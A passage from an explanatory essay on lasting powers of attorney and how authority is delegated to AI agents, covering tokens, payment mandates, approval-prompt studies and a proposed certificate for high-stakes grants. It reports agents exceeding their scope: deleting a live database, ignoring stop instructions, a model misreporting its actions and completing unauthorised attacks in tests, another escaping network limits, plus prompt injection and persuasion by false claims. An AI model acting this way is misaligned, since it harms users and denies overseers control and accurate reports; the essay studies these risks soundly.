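Nobody can appoint an AI system as an attorney under an LPA. Section 10 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires an attorney to be an adult individual or, for property and financial affairs only, a trust corporation, and software is neither. If Joan named a chatbot as her only attorney, the document would confer no authority. But people already use AI agents, which act for a user with limited step-by-step approval, to book their travel, send their messages and spend their money. They grant this authority by logging in, ticking boxes and typing instructions. An attorney such as David may well do the same.

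### How far an attorney may use AI

At common law, agents must generally make the decisions entrusted to them personally, though they may take advice and delegate routine work. The OPG's guide for property attorneys, *LP11 Getting started as an attorney*, reminds them that the donor "trusts you to make decisions for them". An attorney also cannot appoint a substitute. No court seems to have decided how these rules apply to an attorney who uses AI, but the attorney can probably use it to help with a decision, though not to make the decision.

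David could have an AI system sort Joan's post, list her bills and point out that her insurance has doubled, just as he could ask a bookkeeper. Letting it pay the gas bill every month is hardly different from setting up a direct debit. He has to keep Joan's affairs confidential, so he should find out where her bank statements will go before he uploads them.

Suppose instead that Joan needs to sell investments to pay for care, and David tells an agent to choose which ones and sell them. The best-interests test still applies to David himself. The agent could email Helen for her views and summarise her reply. But if David never reads the summary, he has not taken Helen's views into account and has no belief of his own that the sale is in Joan's best interests.

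The position is less clear when the agent makes a recommendation and David clicks "approve". The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) describes "automation bias", in which people trust an automated system so much that they give other information too little weight. If David had approved forty recommendations without opening any of them, a court might doubt that he had decided each one himself. He would be safer asking for the agent's reasons and noting why he agreed with them.

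A trust corporation could automate far more of its work than David could. But the Act requires a reasonable belief about the donor's best interests. The Law Commission explains that, in criminal law, a company generally has a state of mind only if the law can attribute a natural person's state of mind to it. If the same is true here, a corporation that left every decision to software would have nobody whose belief the law could attribute to it.

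### Responsibility without legal personality

The Law Commission published its paper in July 2025 to raise awareness and proposes no reforms in it. Its main example of an AI agent is one that plans and books a holiday, perhaps negotiating the room price with the hotel's own agent. The paper uses "agent" as an engineering term and does not work through the law of principal and agent, so it does not settle when such a booking would bind the user.

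It is much clearer about legal personality, the status that lets a person or company own property, make contracts and be a party to a lawsuit. AI systems do not have it, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. If an agent lost Joan's savings, she would need a claim against David or someone in the supply chain, such as the company that sold the agent or the developer of the underlying model. The Law Commission warns of "liability gaps" in which no one is liable, but adds that they may not arise and that the law already leaves some harms without a remedy. Joan's most obvious first claim would be against David, because his duties as attorney do not pass to the software.

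The paper also considers giving some AI systems legal personality. This might fill the gaps and encourage innovation, and a system that could be liable might have an incentive to behave safely. But developers could use the system to shield themselves from claims, and a judgment against it would be worth little unless it had its own money. The Law Commission doubts that any current system is advanced enough. Even if Parliament granted some AI systems legal personality, they would be neither adult individuals nor trust corporations, so Parliament would also have to change section 10 before Joan could appoint one.

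Agency law has a rule for people who deal with an agent but cannot see the agent's instructions. Under "apparent authority", a principal may be bound by what an outsider reasonably believed the agent could do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, think it is uncertain how this rule applies to AI. They cite a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, and lost. The chatbot belonged to the airline, so the case only indirectly supports holding a customer to what her own agent does, and it does not bind English courts.

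### Permissions, instructions and prompts

An account permission lets one piece of software use an account held somewhere else. Suppose Joan wants her calendar app to show her flights. She logs in to the airline's website and approves the app's request, and the airline issues the app an access token, a piece of data the app sends whenever it requests her bookings. The app never receives her password. The token can limit what the app may do and for how long. The usual standard for this is OAuth 2.0.

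South and colleagues note that one reason for OAuth was to let access continue while the user is absent. This is convenient when she is asleep, but the airline's computers cannot detect whether she is asleep or has lost capacity. The software therefore has no equivalent of the common-law rule that ends an ordinary power of attorney when the donor loses capacity, and the token keeps working until it expires or somebody cancels it.

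A user can also give standing instructions for future actions, most simply by typing them in ordinary English, for example "spend no more than £700". South and colleagues consider this too unreliable to use alone. Phrases such as "private emails" are ambiguous, and an attacker can hide text in a web page that diverts the agent from its task (prompt injection). They prefer a limit that ordinary software enforces. If a booking site stores the card and rejects any payment over £700, the limit holds even if the agent has misunderstood or an attacker has taken control of it.

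In one proposed compromise, the user writes a policy in English, an AI system translates it into formal rules, and the user checks the rules before they take effect. Its proponents concede that users may miss errors in the translation, especially in long policies.

Approval prompts let the user decide whether to allow an action when the agent is about to take it. A policy might allow some actions, forbid others and require the agent to ask about everything else, so the user does not have to foresee every case. But people who see too many requests start granting them without reading them, a problem known as "prompt fatigue".

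An AI agent may also routinely hand part of its task to a second agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains that the second agent treats the first one's instructions as the user's own. A task the user never asked for therefore looks authorised. To guard against this, Anthropic checks the work when the first agent hands it over and again when the results come back.

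### Signed credentials and payment mandates

South and colleagues propose three linked credentials that would let a website verify whom an agent represents. A user ID token identifies the person, and an agent ID token identifies the AI system and may describe its abilities and limits. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to both tokens and sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how a website can find out whether the user has cancelled it. The user registers the agent with an identity provider, such as Google, although the agent's supplier could do this automatically.

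Under this design, an identity provider that handles every login could track what a person's agents do across many sites, and a user might have to log in separately to authorise each service. As with digital signing of an LPA, the signature would show only that someone had used Joan's key, so the proposal goes a little too far in saying that it should ensure the user "knowingly granted" the listed powers.

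Payment companies have built narrower tools. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's authorisation in signed mandates tied to the transaction's contents, and returns receipts. OpenAI and Stripe's protocol standardises how agents check out, and Visa's lets a merchant verify an agent. An imaginary purchase shows how such tools could work together, though real products may arrange them differently. David wants to visit Helen in Canada and will pay with his own money.

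1. David logs in to a travel site and lets his agent use the card stored there for purchases of up to £700. The site issues a token that records the limit and an expiry date.
2. He tells the agent to find a return flight to Toronto in the second week of March.
3. The agent compares fares, chooses one at £640 and asks him to approve it.
4. David approves, and his phone signs a mandate that names the seller, the flight and the price. The signature covers a hash, a short code computed from those details that changes if any of them changes.
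5. The payment provider checks that the signature came from David's key, that the hash matches the order, that the price is within the limit and that the permission is still in force.
6. The provider takes the money and sends a receipt.

If someone altered the price to £940 after David signed, the hash would no longer match and the payment would fail. A separate danger is that an attacker or a software fault might present a copied mandate twice. *Provable Authority* reports that Lan and colleagues have proposed an addition to Google's protocol that makes each mandate usable only once. The paper's own design also limits total spending, because an agent limited to £700 per purchase could otherwise buy two tickets at £640 each.

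None of these checks would help if David wrongly thought the ticket was refundable. He might also have used Joan's card by mistake if it was the one stored on the site. The checks would confirm that his agent had permission to charge the card, but not that a trip to Toronto was a proper use of his mother's money. He could reduce the risk of a mix-up by issuing one credential for his own affairs and another for hers. South and colleagues suggest a similar separation between people's work and private lives.

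### How closely people look at what they approve

Much of the evidence from 2025–26 comes from Anthropic and concerns Claude Code, its agent for programmers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, while the engineering article gives 93 per cent. Most of the commands were probably harmless, and a user who read them carefully would have approved them too, so neither figure is proof of carelessness.

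The company's experiment is stronger evidence because the right answer was known. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more earlier prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They were also working in a test environment where a mistake would not harm them, so people may take more care with their own files.

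Anthropic also tested an automated reviewer, a second AI system that allows or blocks each action in the user's place. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers had also missed 110 of the 116 it failed to block. The company used these results to justify making automated review the default for many Claude Code users from August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Anthropic designed the comparison and has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption, but the gap between the testers and the reviewer is too large for those facts alone to explain.

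The reviewer does less well on another test. Anthropic reports in the engineering article that the reviewer missed 17 per cent of a small sample of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's words as permission for the action. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to some code) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. An attorney who reads a power too broadly makes the same kind of mistake. Anthropic says that the system should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

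Users scrutinised plans much more closely, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude Code submitted for approval. Some must have wanted the work done another way, so the figure doesn't measure how often users spotted danger. It does suggest that people pay more attention to one substantial decision than to a small one late in a long series.

Many users also write standing rules so that they do not have to decide each time. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5 per cent allowed any command and another 43 per cent had rules with much the same effect. Similarly, nearly all the enduring powers of attorney (EPAs) that reached the court gave general authority to the attorney. Broad authority may be sensible for a programmer working on disposable files, but it is also the easiest kind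 to grant.

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests that experience changes how people supervise. Among people who had joined Claude Code since September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

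Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruptions therefore show that people were steering the work, but they are much weaker evidence of whether people would catch a harmful action. People who complete 750 sessions are also likely to be those the agent has worked well for.

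Besides Claude Code, the same study examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. About 73 per cent appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000 actions, appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common in the most complex tasks (67 per cent) than in the simplest (87 per cent). Claude made these classifications, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying records. They could not always tell real actions from tests, or see whether a person reviewed the work later. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering.

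These studies measured clicks, settings and interruptions. The researchers did not ask users to explain what they had authorised, the way Anne asked Joan. We also cannot learn much from programmers and paid testers about a woman of 81 who lets an agent do her shopping. She would see fewer prompts in a day, so fatigue might affect her less, but she would also be less likely to recognise a dangerous request.

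### Authority for AI agents compared with an LPA

The table covers both the methods in use and those that researchers have proposed. "Assumed" means that nobody has to find out.

| Function | Under an LPA | With an AI agent: checked, and by whom | With an AI agent: only assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Assumed by the OPG for now; banks usually check the attorney | The login service checks the user's account. A merchant can check the agent if both use a scheme such as Visa's or the one South and colleagues propose. | The account holder is the person using the account |
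| Scope | The certificate provider checks that the donor understands it | The website checks each request against the token, and the payment provider checks the purchase against the mandate. An automated reviewer may judge other actions. | The AI system reads a plain-English instruction as the user meant it |
| Understanding | Checked by the certificate provider | Nobody checks | A user who clicks or signs knows what she is allowing |
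| Freedom from pressure | Checked by the certificate provider | Nobody checks | The user is acting freely |
| Public record | Kept by the OPG, and anyone can request a search | There is no public record. Companies keep private logs and receipts. | Somebody will read the logs |
| Revocation | The donor can revoke while she has capacity, and the court can intervene later | The website refuses an expired token, and a cancelled one if it checks the current status | The user remembers the permission and is still able to cancel it |

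## Whether a certificate should be required before high-stakes grants to AI

Anne asked Joan what David would be able to do, and whether anyone had told her to appoint him. Nobody asks a user similar questions before she gives an AI agent access to her bank account. The law could require a certificate for such grants too, at least when a lot is at stake. A search found no published proposal to require an independent person to certify the user's understanding and freedom from pressure, so the argument for one is reconstructed here.

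### The closest proposals

The nearest proposal is in Future Nexus' *AI is about to get your credit card. Who signs off?* (2026), an opinion article by the head of product at Proof, which sells identity checks. He compares a signed payment mandate to a power of attorney with a narrow scope and a time limit. He wants an independent party to vouch for the user's identity and intent, because otherwise AI companies would be vouching for themselves and merchants would be writing their own receipts. Much the same reasoning lies behind the list of people who may not certify an LPA. But the records he describes prove only that the right person agreed to particular terms, not that she understood them. His company would also gain from a rule requiring such records.

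*Power of Attorney Model* (Akram, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed only to read messages on a work chat service but posted in a channel, and Akram was banned. The blog post, which an AI system helped to draft, calls for the equivalent of a notary and a witness, and for public records of who delegated what. It doesn't propose that the notary find out what the user thinks she is delegating.

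Other proposals would check the agent or its supplier. *Delegation Rights* (2026) would certify agents task by task, so that permission to compare products would not include permission to pay for them. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate discussion draft, would make suppliers register with the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, and let independent bodies assess them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would require a human or a third party to approve some permissions in fields such as health care. This approval is meant to stop outsiders tricking an agent into misusing valid credentials, not to question the user.

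The argument for a certificate needs five premises:

1. Some grants of authority to AI agents are broad and hard to reverse.
2. Many of the people who make such grants do not understand them.
3. An independent person can tell whether they do.
4. Requiring a certificate would stop or improve bad grants.
5. The benefit would justify the cost.

Each of these could be true of only some grants, so the argument may support requiring a certificate for a few kinds of grant even if it fails for most.

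### Grants that are hard to undo

A user can usually cancel an agent's permission in a minute but may not be able to undo what the agent has already done. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites a coding agent that deleted a live database and its backups in about nine seconds. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming and did not stop when she told it to.

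Users seem to recognise the danger when they can see it. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use an agent for five everyday tasks and rate each out of five. When the agent emailed a professor, trust was lowest (3.10) and the wish to approve actions first was highest (4.65). Choosing the right file to hand in for a grade carried higher stakes, but the students could check the file. They also disliked the agent acting without showing them first, even when they thought the result was good. With 20 students and only one email task, the study can't separate the effect of irreversibility from that of embarrassment in front of a professor.

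Some grants of authority to AI, such as standing control of someone's savings, are broad and can have irreversible effects. It is less clear whether they should require a certificate. The LPA certificate protects a donor who may later be unable to watch the attorney or revoke the power. A healthy man of 30 who gives an AI agent control of his savings can still revoke that authority. If he gave his brother the same authority under an ordinary power of attorney, English law would not require anyone to certify that he understood it.

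The comparison with an LPA therefore works only where the AI user is also unable to supervise. He may later lose capacity while the software keeps running, or the agent may act faster than anyone could intervene, as it did with the database. The man of 30 may be as unable to intervene for nine seconds as Joan would be for years, and an agent can send a bank transfer in nine seconds.

### What people understand when they grant authority

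Even professionals have only a partial view of what agents do. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed another 115. The practitioners understood an agent mainly through what they could see and review, such as its output and logs, and were less clear about its decisions and how it used data out of their sight. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports on 31 people observed trying two agent systems. The participants had mistaken ideas of how the agents worked and trusted them too early.

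Yan's experiment comes closest to how a retired person might use an agent. The 113 participants had no software background, and each supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused each action. Another left the decisions to an automated reviewer. The last group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

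The people who had thought about their limits beforehand blocked the least overreach, about 20 percentage points less than the people who judged every action and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent then asked, they mostly agreed. They had themselves approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in their group.

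This doesn't prove that they misunderstood, since some may have thought an unrequested action was helpful, and none of them stood to lose real money. But it suggests that a user could correctly tell a certificate provider "it will ask me first" and still go on to approve almost everything. The provider would do better to ask her for an example of something she would refuse.

Many users probably misunderstand everyday grants to agents. It is a reasonable guess that many also misunderstand the largest grants, but none of these studies looked at people handing over their life savings, who may well read more carefully than people in an experiment.

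### Whether anyone else can judge

The most serious objection to requiring a certificate is that nobody can reliably predict what an advanced AI agent will do. People have long experience of relatives who misuse money, and a donor may have known her attorney for forty years. An AI agent may be a few weeks old, and its developer learns how it behaves by testing it and is sometimes surprised. A neighbour can hardly certify that the user knows what the agent will do if the experts don't know.

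Under English law, the certificate provider certifies that the donor understands the scope of the authority, not that she can foresee how the attorney will behave. In the same way, an AI user would need to understand that the agent can send all of his money to anyone, from what date it can do so, and how he can stop it. His bank can state these facts about access exactly, even if nobody knows what the agent will do.

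An agent also has choices to make within its scope. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that instructions are always incomplete, so an AI agent, like a human one, has to interpret them and use discretion. If it asked for clarification every time, the user would gain little by delegating. A donor accepts the same uncertainty when she appoints an attorney. A certificate provider could at least check that the user knows the agent will fill in gaps.

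### Agents that exceed their scope

Understanding the scope of a grant protects the user only if the agent stays within it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not reliably stay within scope. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on telling the user what it had done. In some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions.

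Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could continue a task without asking permission and use outside tools even when that might be unsafe. It had also improved at finishing difficult jobs, and Jain said it was hard to make an agent persist through obstacles while keeping it within its limits. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the original report did not name. These accounts all rely on one *Wall Street Journal* article, and none says how often the model exceeded its scope.

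The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model that OpenAI did release, in simulated cybersecurity exercises, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The model completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it identified an action as out of scope in its reasoning but went ahead on the ground that the action was harmless or had not been expressly forbidden. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. The results show that a clear instruction may not be enough, though they do not estimate how often an agent would misuse a savings account.

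Human attorneys also exceed their authority, as Miss Buckley's niece did by investing in reptiles. The law deals with them afterwards, by making them account for the money or removing them. These remedies are weaker against software, because nobody can sue it and a claim against its supplier may fail. The AI user's great advantage over an LPA donor is that he can still cancel, but he will only do so if he finds out that something is wrong, and inaccurate reporting by the AI makes that less likely.

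The certificate could allow for some of this by treating the scope as everything the agent's access lets it do, whatever the user has told it. *Governing AI Agents* quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's remark that a fiduciary's permitted purpose "is narrower than the purposes for which he is capable of using that power". An LPA donor needs to understand both what the attorney is permitted to do and what the attorney would be able to do. A user whose agent may disregard instructions should base the decision on what the agent would be able to do, and a certificate provider can check that the user has done so.

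That still assumes that the technical limits hold. Digital Trends also reports that another OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. A conversation with the user cannot prevent such a failure or show that one is likely. Doing so requires people who can test the agent, so a certificate for the user could supplement checks on the agent but not replace them.

### A retired man's savings

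Peter, an imaginary retired bus driver of 74, has £180,000 in savings. He wants an AI agent to manage the money permanently, moving it to wherever it earns the most. Ruth, a friend of twelve years, has agreed to question him first. Most of her questions adapt the four points from *Re K, Re F*. Her question about alternatives follows Stone King, who say that a donor should understand the foreseeable consequences of making the power in different terms or appointing somebody else.

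| Ruth's question | Peter's answer | What they do about it |
|---|---|---|
| What is the most it could do with your money? | Move it to the account with the best rate. | He is wrong, because his login also allows payments to anyone. He limits the agent to transfers between his own accounts. |
| Which of your limits does the bank enforce? | He has told the agent not to touch £40,000 that he needs for a new roof. | The bank has no record of this. He moves the £40,000 to an account the agent cannot reach. |
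| What happens if you are too ill to check? | It would stop, surely. | It would carry on. He sets the permission to expire after six months. |
| How would you find out that something was wrong, and how would you stop it? | It sends him a report every week. He would tell it to stop. | The agent writes the report. He decides to read the bank's statements as well, and learns how to cancel the permission at the bank. |
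| Could you give it less, or ask a person instead? | It could suggest moves and he could make them, but he would forget. | Nothing. He has thought about it. |
| Whose idea was this? | The app offered when he asked about interest rates. | Ruth asks to see the conversation. |

At first, Peter's understanding of the grant was equivalent to knowing only that Cousin William would look after his property. The interview left him with a much safer arrangement, and Ruth needed no opinion on how the AI system works. Certificates probably help more often by improving a grant in this way than by stopping it.

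Ruth did need to know what Peter's login allowed, though, and this is harder to find out than what an LPA allows. A property and financial affairs LPA uses one standard form, which she could read in an evening, but agents come from many companies, each with its own settings. Unless the bank stated plainly what the agent could access, Ruth would have to rely on Peter's account of it, or on the agent's.

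Her certificate could also go out of date quickly. An LPA donor who wants a different attorney has to make a new LPA, but the supplier of Peter's agent may replace the underlying model next month without asking him. The agent may also pass work to other agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that consent without a clear scope can spread indefinitely this way to parties the user never meant to authorise. The American draft bill would forbid an agent to hand its authority to another company's system without the user's specific, revocable permission. Repeating the interview after every software update would be impractical, but a certificate could reasonably lapse whenever the agent's access widened.

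### Persuasion by the AI itself

An LPA certificate provider looks for a relative who may be pressuring the donor. When the authority is going to an AI agent, the one persuading the donor may be the agent itself or a chatbot from the company that sells it.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations. The AI systems shifted people's views on British policy questions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3p compared with a neutral chat, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6p.

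The way the AI systems persuaded people would make Ruth's job difficult. Their advantage seemed to come from the number of factual claims they made, about 37 in a conversation, and people could hardly tell which were accurate. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had made things up. If an AI system had persuaded Peter this way, he would not feel pressured, and he would sincerely give Ruth plenty of reasons for his choice. A donor's own reasons are normally good evidence that the choice is theirs, but here they would be much weaker evidence.

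They might not show undue pressure either. Honest argument from a relative is not undue pressure, and it is hard to see why the law should treat software more strictly. But if the software falsely told Peter that the bank would refund any loss, he would have agreed because of a false claim. Ruth could discover this only by reading the conversation and checking the claims that mattered most to him, so she asked to see it. For the same reason, records of such conversations should be easy to produce.

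The experiments are also somewhat encouraging for her. When the researchers made an AI system write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A slow conversation with Ruth, with the app closed, would at least give Peter time to consider one claim before hearing the next.

The participants in these experiments were online volunteers who risked at most a pound, and none had to decide whether to give an AI system authority over anything. People may be much harder to persuade when their savings are at stake. The effects also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the shift in opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A user who granted a permission because of a persuasive chat may therefore think differently when it comes up for renewal. The study provides little evidence about the effect of waiting a week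 or two, because the researchers did not ask anyone again that soon.

### A company's purchasing

Suppose the board of a furniture maker wants to authorise an AI agent to choose suppliers, negotiate prices and place orders worth about £12 million a year. A certificate provider would first have to decide whom to question. The company makes the grant, but only its directors can understand it, and four of the five may be relying on the one who proposed it. The provider would therefore have to question each director separately.

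She might first ask how much the agent could spend before anybody noticed. If it can place orders of up to £50,000 with no daily limit, a hundred orders at the full amount would commit the company to £5 million overnight. She might then ask who would buy the timber if the board switched the agent off. If the company has dismissed its eight buyers, the board can cancel the agent's access in a minute but may need a year to rebuild the team. The directors may not have considered that this makes the grant close to irreversible in practice.

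The directors would probably speak openly about the pressure they are under. Two competitors have already automated their buying and cut their prices by 4 per cent, and the board thinks it has to follow. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect this kind of pressure to become common. They argue that companies that insist on strict human oversight will be at a serious disadvantage to those that give AI systems substantial control, and may be unable to compete at all.

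The certificate provider can discover this competitive pressure by asking, but she can do little about it. The English test seems to require a person applying the pressure, and here it comes only from the market. If she refused to certify, the company would face the same competitors with higher costs. A board makes an ordinary business decision when it understands the risk and accepts it to avoid losing customers.

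The case for certifying companies is weaker than the case for certifying Peter for other reasons too. A company cannot get dementia, its directors already owe it a duty of care, and it can pay for expert advice. The questions about total spending and the missing buyers are worth asking, but an auditor or a sceptical director could ask them without any new law.

### Harm from many reasonable grants

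Ten thousand boards could each be right to make the same decision, and the combined result could still be bad. This is the central worry of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well largely because they need people's work and cooperation. As AI systems replace people in one role after another, that need weakens, and so does people's influence over economies and governments. This can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its user asked.

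A certificate provider assesses one grant at a time, so the provider would not detect the combined effect of many grants. The furniture maker's board understands its grant and makes it freely, so it should receive a certificate, and so should the other 9,999 boards. Requiring certificates might even make the combined result look more acceptable than it is.

A register would help a little, because it would allow large grants to be counted. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much they spend without supervision. A register could show the number of large grants in each industry, their spending limits and how many were renewed. It would not show what the agents spent, or cover grants below the registration threshold. An annual return from companies showing what their agents spent would probably be more useful.

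A public register of individuals' grants could do harm. The OPG lets anyone who knows a person's name, address and date of birth search for that person's LPA. A similar search for AI grants would help a fraudster find people of Peter's age whose savings an agent controls. It would be safer to publish only totals, and to let a bank check an individual entry when an agent tries to use its authority.

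The prediction that the register would test is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues and similar writers, and identifies their shared assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption. This disagreement is a reason to collect the figures, which would give some evidence of whether people are handing over control, though they would not stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to be mostly "stopgaps", because the more such limits cost, the more reason companies have to get round them.

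### The cost of a million certificates

OpenAI said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week. If one in 1,000 of them made one high-stakes grant a year, they would need 1.2 million certificates a year. The OPG alone received more applications than that in 2025–26, and ChatGPT's users are spread around the world. Finding enough certificate providers looks possible at this scale.

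Some invented figures give a rough idea of the cost. If each interview and its notes took 45 minutes, 1.2 million interviews would take 900,000 hours, or about 600 people working 1,500 hours a year. At £50 per interview, the total would be £60 million. The earlier example of a million grants assumed that 1 per cent were flawed and that certificate providers caught half of those. At the same rates, they would catch 6,000 flawed grants here, at a cost of £10,000 each.

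On those assumptions, the certificate is worth its cost only if a flawed grant would otherwise lose the user more than £10,000 on average. The threshold should really be higher, because the calculation leaves out the cost of wrongly refusing sound grants. Peter's £180,000 is well above it, and an agent's £500 grocery budget is far below it.

The definition of "high-stakes" matters more than any of the other figures. If it covered one user in ten, 60,000 people would have to work full time on 120 million certificates a year. Most of the extra grants would be small, so the average loss prevented would fall as the total cost rose. Interviewers handling so many small grants would probably also hurry.

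Delay could be as much of a problem as money. Witherden reported in *Power of attorney system to go online* that LPAs were taking about 20 weeks to register when the Powers of Attorney Act 2023 became law. Few people would wait that long for software they can switch on today. Others might give the agent their password, and the bank would then find it hard to tell the agent from the customer. Banks can turn away an unregistered LPA because the attorney has to show them the document. A rule for AI agents would work only if agents had to identify themselves and banks refused those without a certificate.

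Having an AI system conduct the interview would be quicker and cheaper, but medicine gives some reason for caution. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review of research on consent to operations, discusses systems that ask patients to explain the procedure in their own words. It concludes that a completed explanation does not by itself establish capacity, free choice or valid consent, and that a clinician must still assess these. In one British study, 87.6 per cent of people judged consent valid when AI had supported it, but only 59.5 per cent were satisfied, compared with over 93 per cent when they believed the same exchange came from a doctor. If the company that supplied the agent also supplied the interviewing system, it would have a conflict of interest. An AI system could still prepare the questions for Ruth.

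### Caps, expiry dates and waiting periods

Several simpler measures would have protected Peter without an interview.

| Measure | How it would protect Peter | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | The bank blocks payments above £500 a week | Repeated small losses, and harm that does not involve payments |
| Expiry date | The permission ends after six months, even if he is ill | Anything the agent does before then, and a renewal he approves without thinking |
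| Waiting period | He has two weeks to reconsider or talk to his daughter | A misunderstanding that nobody corrects during the wait |
| Certificate above a threshold only | He has the interview because his savings exceed £10,000 | Large grants that users split into smaller ones |
| Legal duties on the supplier | He has someone to claim against if the agent acts against his interests | The loss itself, which has already happened |

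A spending cap is a better answer than a certificate to the problem that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because the bank enforces the cap. Combined with a six-month expiry date, a cap of £500 a week would limit his total loss from payments to £13,000. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends similar controls, including limits on transaction value for agents without a good record, permissions that last only as long as the task, and automatic cancellation when a monitoring system detects suspicious behaviour.

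Waiting periods are easy to impose but probably protect people less than a certificate would. The four-week wait for an LPA is useful only to people who know about the application. If nobody told Peter's daughter about the agent, she could not object during the two-week wait. The wait would be more useful if Peter had to name someone for the bank to notify.

Duties on suppliers would cover the agent's conduct, which a certificate does not cover. Stanford HAI, a research institute, argues that the companies that develop and deploy high-stakes agents should be fiduciaries, with a duty to act in users' best interests within the delegated task. The American draft bill includes such duties, and Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, notes that users could not waive them. An agent would have to follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and keep real-time records that the user could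 ask to see. The records would be useful to Peter even if he never made a claim, provided they came from a more reliable source than the agent's own summary.

None of these measures can reveal that Peter thinks the agent will stop if he falls ill, or that a chatbot has told him something false. An interview can, but it is expensive, and he would need it less if a bad grant could cost him only a few thousand pounds. It therefore makes sense for banks to apply caps and expiry dates to every agent by default, and to require a certificate only when an individual wants to remove them for a sum he could not afford to lose. That would keep the number of interviews low and reserve them for grants that, like an LPA, are large, lasting and hard for the user to supervise.

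The case for even this limited requirement depends on a guess about how many bad grants an interview would catch. A bank could test that guess fairly cheaply. It could offer interviews to a random half of the customers who asked to lift their caps, and give the other half only a written warning. A week later it could ask everyone what their agent was able to do and how to stop it. Over the following year it could compare how many customers in each group had restored the caps, cancelled the agent or lost money.
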